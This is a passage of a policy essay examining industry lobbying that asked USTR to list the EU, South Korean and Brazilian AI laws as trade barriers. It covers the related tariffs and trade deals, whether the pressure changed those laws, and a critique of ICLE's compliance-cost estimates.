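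Shared mistakes would be better evidence that USTR drew on CCIA's complaints. If CCIA's error about "high-impact" AI in South Korea appeared in an NTE report, USTR would almost certainly have taken it from CCIA or from someone who had copied CCIA. The 2024 entry on the AI Act suggests a different origin, since USTR's concern about source code was not among CCIA's main objections. Another filer may have raised it, or USTR's staff may have thought of it.

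### From the list to tariffs and trade deals

On 2 April 2025, Trump held up the NTE report while announcing "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. The gesture suggested that the tariffs answered the barriers in the report, but USTR's published formula did not use them. It divided the US deficit in goods with each partner by US imports of goods from that partner, and the administration then halved the result. For the EU in 2024, the deficit was about $236 billion and imports were about $606 billion:

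236 ÷ 606 ≈ 39%, which halves to roughly 20%

The EU's initial rate was 20%, and repealing the AI Act would not have changed any number used to calculate it. The report served as a public justification for the tariffs and, more importantly, as a list of demands for later negotiations. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used does not authorise tariffs.

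By the time of the 2026 report, USTR had signed reciprocal trade agreements with nine partners and concluded framework agreements with others, including the EU and South Korea but not Brazil. JETRO observed that the digital subjects in these agreements do not fully match those in the NTE report. The signed agreements emphasize protecting source code and banning customs duties on electronic transmissions, while the report focuses on competition rules and platform regulation. A promise about source code could affect a future AI law that lets regulators inspect a model's code, but the EU, South Korea and Brazil are not among the nine partners.

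The US–EU joint statement of August 2025 commits both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". It includes one specific European promise, not to adopt or maintain network usage fees, and it rules out customs duties on electronic transmissions. It also says the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It does not mention the AI Act, although it names other European laws that American companies disliked, including those on deforestation and carbon emissions from imports. The general phrase on digital trade barriers still leaves room to raise the Act later. In May 2026, USTR was still telling Brussels to deal with the non-tariff barriers covered by the deal, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026).

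South Korea came under more direct pressure over its digital rules. Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Should Pursue a Digital Trade Deal with the U.S.* reports that Trump threatened to retaliate against countries whose new digital regulations targeted American firms on the day he met President Lee Jae Myung in August 2025. In November, both countries promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital services, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting with President Lee* (2025). They named network usage fees and online platform regulation, but not the AI Basic Act. An American official could argue that the promise covers AI because AI is a digital service, though the examples suggest the negotiators had other laws in mind.

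USTR went further with Brazil, opening a section 301 investigation in July 2025. Its digital complaints concerned social media companies' liability for what users post, limits on sending personal data abroad, and the government's treatment of electronic payment services. The notice also covered ethanol, deforestation and corruption, but not Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338. In March 2026, USTR opened two large sets of section 301 cases on subjects even further from AI law, excess manufacturing capacity and imports made with forced labour.

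CCIA had also raised AI rules in the Special 301 review of intellectual property. In April 2026 USTR placed the EU on that review's Watch List, which also includes Brazil. USTR said it listed the EU because of a pharmaceutical law, protected regional food names and laws affecting digital copyright. The copyright concern could extend to AI training, but USTR did not single out the AI Act.

### Did American pressure change the laws?

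The best candidate is the EU's delay of its duties for high-risk AI systems. The magazine The American Prospect argues that the EU has retreated on technology regulation "under intense pressure from the U.S." The timing is consistent with that, since the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, three months after the joint statement.

But the Commission had its own reason for a delay, because the technical standards were late, and European companies wanted one too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause. American pressure may have made the decision easier, but there is no good evidence that the EU would have kept to its timetable without it. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to American AI developers, also began on schedule in August 2025.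 Delaying those duties would have been a more valuable concession to Washington.

South Korea's law took effect on its planned date, and the US Commerce Department now treats it as an ordinary condition of doing business. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (2026) advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch a product. The grace period on fines resembles what CCIA had requested in April 2025, but Korean start-ups had also asked for more time, so the government had a domestic reason to grant it.

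Trump's trade policy doesn't explain the main changes to Brazil's PL 2338, because senators rewrote the bill in December 2024, before Trump returned to office and seven months before USTR opened its investigation. Their version was easier on the large social media platforms but added the payment requirement that CCIA most wanted to stop.

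## Is it right to call these AI laws trade barriers?

In October 2025 Public Citizen asked USTR to stop listing AI laws as trade barriers. Its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) name ten kinds of digital policy that USTR should leave out of the 2026 NTE report. One is "AI laws and regulations", with the EU AI Act as the example. The others include privacy laws, digital services taxes, online safety rules and limits on foreign cloud services. Public Citizen also wants USTR to drop many policies unrelated to technology, such as halal certification and European limits on pesticides.

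Public Citizen's comments criticize USTR's report and do not respond to CCIA's entries on AI. Public Citizen filed them the day before CCIA announced its own filing, and they mention neither CCIA nor the Korean and Brazilian AI laws.

Other American critics have focused on trade agreements and the lobbying around them. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky asked USTR whether technology trade associations were trying to use the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) to block AI rules, according to *Warren, Schakowsky Press Trump Admin on Whether Big Tech Lobbyists Are Scheming* (2026), published by Warren's office. A letter to USTR published by Schakowsky's office opposes the agreement's protection of source code and cites a 2023 paper by the campaign group Rethink Trade on how such secrecy rules undermine AI regulation. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions,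 wants trade deals to allow "meaningful oversight" of source code and algorithms so that governments can enforce labour laws, according to BusinessWorld's *AFL-CIO wants bigger say in US digital trade deals*. The two sides therefore argue mostly about principles and seldom about what a particular AI law requires.

### The right to regulate

Public Citizen argues that governments have a right, and even an obligation, to regulate in the public interest. It objects especially to the listing of laws that treat domestic and foreign companies alike, and would limit the NTE report to "actual trade policies, such as tariffs, quotas, or import licensing schemes".

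The industry replies that trade rules already respect this right. CCIA's *Responding to the Myths Holding Back U.S. Action on Digital Trade* (2024) answers statements that Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, made to Congress. It does not discuss AI laws, but its argument would cover them. CCIA says governments may regulate as long as they do not discriminate against trading partners, and that trade agreements contain exceptions for privacy, security and public morals. If a government invokes an exception, the country challenging it must show that a reasonable alternative would achieve the same goal. In WTO disputes, the defending government must first show that its measure is necessary, so the exceptions are somewhat harder to use than CCIA suggests.

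This argument defends trade agreements well but CCIA's AI entries poorly. If neutral laws are a matter for domestic regulators, so is most of what CCIA complains about in the three AI laws, including vague definitions and late standards. CCIA itself had conceded that the lapsed Korean bill did not discriminate by nationality. The NTE report also lacks the safeguards CCIA praises, because listing a law involves no hearing where a government could invoke an exception. Tai told Congress that the report had become a "very, very large catalog of complaints that haven't actually gotten much scrutiny".

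Public Citizen's position has problems too. A legitimate law can still restrict trade, as the industry argued in 2024. Public Citizen writes that USTR labels such policies "illegal trade barriers", but USTR does not find a law illegal by listing it.

Public Citizen also applies its test inconsistently. The policies it wants USTR to drop include limits on foreign cloud services, which by definition treat foreign companies worse. It also wants USTR to list more failures to protect workers and the environment, though these are neither tariffs nor quotas. Its example is a Kenyan law that, it says, would exempt American technology companies from Kenyan courts when their business practices harm workers. Public Citizen is at least open about its reasoning, calling the whole report "a value judgment" about which policies the United States supports.

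A list of the costs exporters face could reasonably include the AI Act. But to accuse a government of unfair treatment by listing its law, USTR needs evidence that the law puts foreign companies at a disadvantage, and CCIA's AI entries contain little such evidence.

### Can a neutral law still discriminate?

A neutrally worded law can still be unfair to foreign companies. For example, a legislature could set a size threshold just above its largest domestic company, so that the law applies only to foreign ones. ICLE, the research organisation that asked USTR to list the AI Act, makes this argument about the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms as "gatekeepers". Five of the seven gatekeepers are American and only one, Booking.com, is European. ICLE adds that EU officials have linked the law to "digital sovereignty", the aim of relying less on foreign technology.

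That is a reasonable case against the Digital Markets Act, although the largest platforms may be American simply because American companies lead the market. The argument is weaker against the AI Act, whose compute threshold applies to France's Mistral AI as well as American developers. ICLE does not mention the threshold in its section on the AI Act and relies mainly on other features of the law.

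The maximum fines under the EU's AI Act depend on worldwide turnover. Suppose two companies each sell €5 billion of AI services in Europe, but one sells nothing elsewhere and the other has a worldwide turnover of €100 billion. At the 3% maximum for breaches of the high-risk duties, the first could be fined up to €150 million and the second up to €3 billion for the same European business. The second company is more likely to be American. However, a German company with the same worldwide turnover would face the same maximum, and a fine based only on European sales might not deter a very large company.

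ICLE has a better point about technical standards. Committees of experts nominated by national standards bodies write the European standards, and ICLE says American companies may comment but not vote. A standard could then favour testing methods that European developers already use. American companies with European subsidiaries can have some influence, because those subsidiaries can join national standards bodies, but a small developer with no office in Europe can't do this. ICLE gives no example of an AI standard that favours Europeans.

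ICLE also objects that the Act reaches companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. It gives the example of a consulting firm in Chicago that uses AI to develop strategy recommendations for a European client. That firm would have few duties under the Act, because most of them apply to high-risk uses and strategy advice is not one. An American company that uses AI to screen job applicants for a European employer would have many more, because that use is high-risk.

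Forced disclosure could be a more serious barrier. A company cannot recover a trade secret once a competitor has it, so a developer might stay out of a profitable market to protect its technology. CCIA's 2024 paper points out that manufacturers also hold valuable algorithms and benefit from rules against forced disclosure of source code. But ICLE's complaint about sharing secrets with competitors concerns the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act requires confidential disclosures to regulators and a public summary of training content, which reveal far less than handing over a model would.

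The European companies' request for a pause also counts against the idea that the EU designed the AI Act to protect them from American competition, since they would be less likely to oppose a law that did so. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also included the Act among "onerous" barriers to innovation in the EU, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

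### How much would the AI Act cost?

For the AI Act, ICLE's claim of more than $100 million a year in direct costs starts with a CCIA estimate of $15.2 million a year for the average large provider of digital services. ICLE then counts "at least 30" major American companies with substantial AI business in the EU and gives a total of more than $450 million. ICLE does not show the calculation, but it appears to be:

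30 × $15.2 million = $456 million

The number of companies is the weak step. The $15.2 million probably comes from the study that CCIA announced in CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025). An earlier summary of CCIA's research, CCIA's *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025), put the cost of complying with EU digital rules at $430 million a year for a single large company and $2.2 billion for the five largest. If the AI Act figure is also an average for those five, their total is:

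5 × $15.2 million = $76 million

That is below $100 million. ICLE can get above that figure only by assuming that the other 25 companies spend about as much as the five largest. Some specialist AI developers might, since AI is their whole business, but ICLE offers no evidence that these companies do. Its claim about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has a similar problem. ICLE cites a CCIA estimate of direct costs that comes to just over $55 million for the five largest companies combined.

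By CCIA's own figures, the AI Act accounts for only about 3.5% of the $430 million that a large company spends complying with EU digital rules. CCIA attributes roughly $1 billion of the $2.2 billion total to the Digital Markets Act and $750 million to the Digital Services Act, which covers online content.

ICLE nevertheless places the AI Act in USTR's highest range, above $500 million a year. It reaches that range by adding "hundreds of millions" in revenue lost when Apple, Google and Meta delayed AI features in Europe, without showing a calculation. The best-known delays by Apple and Meta, however, involved other EU laws. ICLE also mixes compliance costs with lost exports. USTR asks how much exports would grow without the barrier, and a company that spends $15 million on compliance may still export as much as before. Even $456 million would equal only about 0.2% of the $220 billion in information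 and communications services that ICLE says the United States has recently exported to the EU each year.

CCIA's headline figure for all EU digital regulation is much larger, at up to $97.6 billion a year. It consists of $2.2 billion in compliance costs, $32.9 billion in lost revenue and $62.5 billion in potential fines and penalties. Companies would pay nearly two-thirds of the total only if regulators found violations and imposed very large fines.

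ICLE cites compliance costs for small companies of up to €400,000 per high-risk system. Mueller's announcement, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gives the same figure, but as the cost to a small or mid-sized business under the Commission's original proposal. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a critique of the early estimates, describes Mueller's organisation, the Center for Data Innovation, as a "high-profile US lobbyist". ICLE is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. It concludes that these costs protect established European firms, but small European companies pay them too, and many of the large companies best able to absorb them are American.

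ICLE does not disclose its donors. Tax filings show that it received $100,000 from CCIA in 2022 and $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists the groups that receive the largest contributions from its US policy team, including CCIA and the "International Policy Network", which appears to be ICLE's legal name. CCIA also funded *Implications of the European Union's Digital Regulations*, Suominen's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

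ICLE has taken money from CCIA and bases its AI Act estimate on CCIA's number, so it does not provide independent support for CCIA's case. Funding does not make an estimate wrong, though, and Google's list also includes groups that often criticise technology companies, such as Access Now and the American Civil Liberties Union.

### Trade threats and open debate

Critics also object to how companies can use the list. Trade negotiators may bargain away in private an AI law that a legislature debated in public for years. In testimony to Congress, Public Citizen criticised the "unacceptable process" behind the reciprocal trade agreements and said that the agreements target public-interest laws from the NTE reports. St. Louis writes that Trump "bullied" countries into signing by threatening tariffs. USTR itself connected the list to the agreements when it released the 2026 report, quoting Trade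 Representative Jamieson Greer as saying that commitments in the agreements were eliminating long-standing barriers.

The industry can reply that companies have no vote in foreign countries, and that asking their own government for help is an ordinary part of trade policy. CCIA's comments are public, and Public Citizen used the same procedure to oppose the industry's requests. CCIA adds in its 2024 paper that trade rules cannot compel a sovereign country to act and only bring "a level of accountability between trading partners".

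This reply justifies filing comments, but not making threats. CCIA's paper predates the 2025 tariffs and did not consider the compulsion a government faces when it risks losing car exports over a technology law. Even ICLE, which wants USTR to list the AI Act and negotiate over it, opposes retaliatory tariffs because they would raise prices for Americans and damage US credibility.

For AI laws, the objection is so far about a risk, since none of the trade deals names an AI law. American companies also took part in the European debate. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, went through nearly a year of consultation. According to Chatham House, some civil society groups accused the code's drafters and the EU's AI Office of giving American technology companies privileged access. A company that lobbies in Brussels and then complains to USTR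 gets a second chance to change a law, this time with the bargaining power of the US government behind it.

### Effects on American AI laws

Public Citizen warns that listing foreign regulations gives companies "ammunition to attack similar U.S. domestic policies". CCIA criticises compute thresholds in foreign AI laws, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses one. If USTR adopted that criticism, a company could quote the US government when arguing against California's law.

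CCIA replies that trade rules govern how governments treat foreign companies and are "irrelevant" to regulation of domestic ones. It also quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn, who told Tai that digital trade agreements do not stop countries from passing privacy laws, citing Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries are good evidence that governments can make digital trade commitments and still regulate.

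However, an American AI law would normally apply to every company selling in the United States, including Canadian and Mexican ones, which USMCA protects. The agreement generally bars governments from demanding those companies' source code as a condition of sale. It has an exception for specific investigations, but lawyers could disagree about whether that would cover a law requiring every developer to submit its code for routine checks before launch. The AFL-CIO endorsed USMCA in 2019, as Gottwald (2026) recalled in *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Finance Committee*, even though the agreement already contained the source code rule.

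The critics' concern therefore applies more to binding trade rules than to the NTE report, which cannot restrict Congress or a state. A listing could still help a bill's opponents politically. But the Trump administration already had a plan to remove regulatory barriers to AI, so it had little need for a trade report to justify opposing strict rules at home.

### Could pressure drive customers away?

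Public Citizen also argues that US attacks on digital regulations could harm American commercial interests. It says the attacks have encouraged calls for "digital sovereignty" in Canada, Brazil, India and Europe, and may lead countries to look for other suppliers. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, describes a related conflict over cloud services. He says the United States claims legal access to data wherever it is stored, then uses trade policy to pressure countries that try to move their data out of reach. A government worried about that access has a reason to choose a provider outside American jurisdiction.

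The industry can answer that the demand for sovereignty predates Trump's tariffs. CCIA's 2024 paper quotes a State Department strategy from May of that year, almost a year before the tariffs, which described a growing willingness to embrace "digital sovereignty and protectionism". The tariffs therefore cannot have started the movement, though they may have strengthened it.

CCIA also warns that if the United States stops promoting open digital markets, more countries will adopt China's model of internet control. It cites Vietnam's requirements to store data locally. The warning is a reason to oppose censorship and data localization, but it has little bearing on the AI Act, which requires neither.

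Public Citizen gives no figures for lost customers, and its prediction is hard to test because governments also want local suppliers for security and industrial policy reasons. The diplomatic harm is easier to see. ICLE recommends that the United States work with Japan, South Korea and other countries against European digital rules, but South Korea has less reason to help while the United States is threatening it over its own digital rules.
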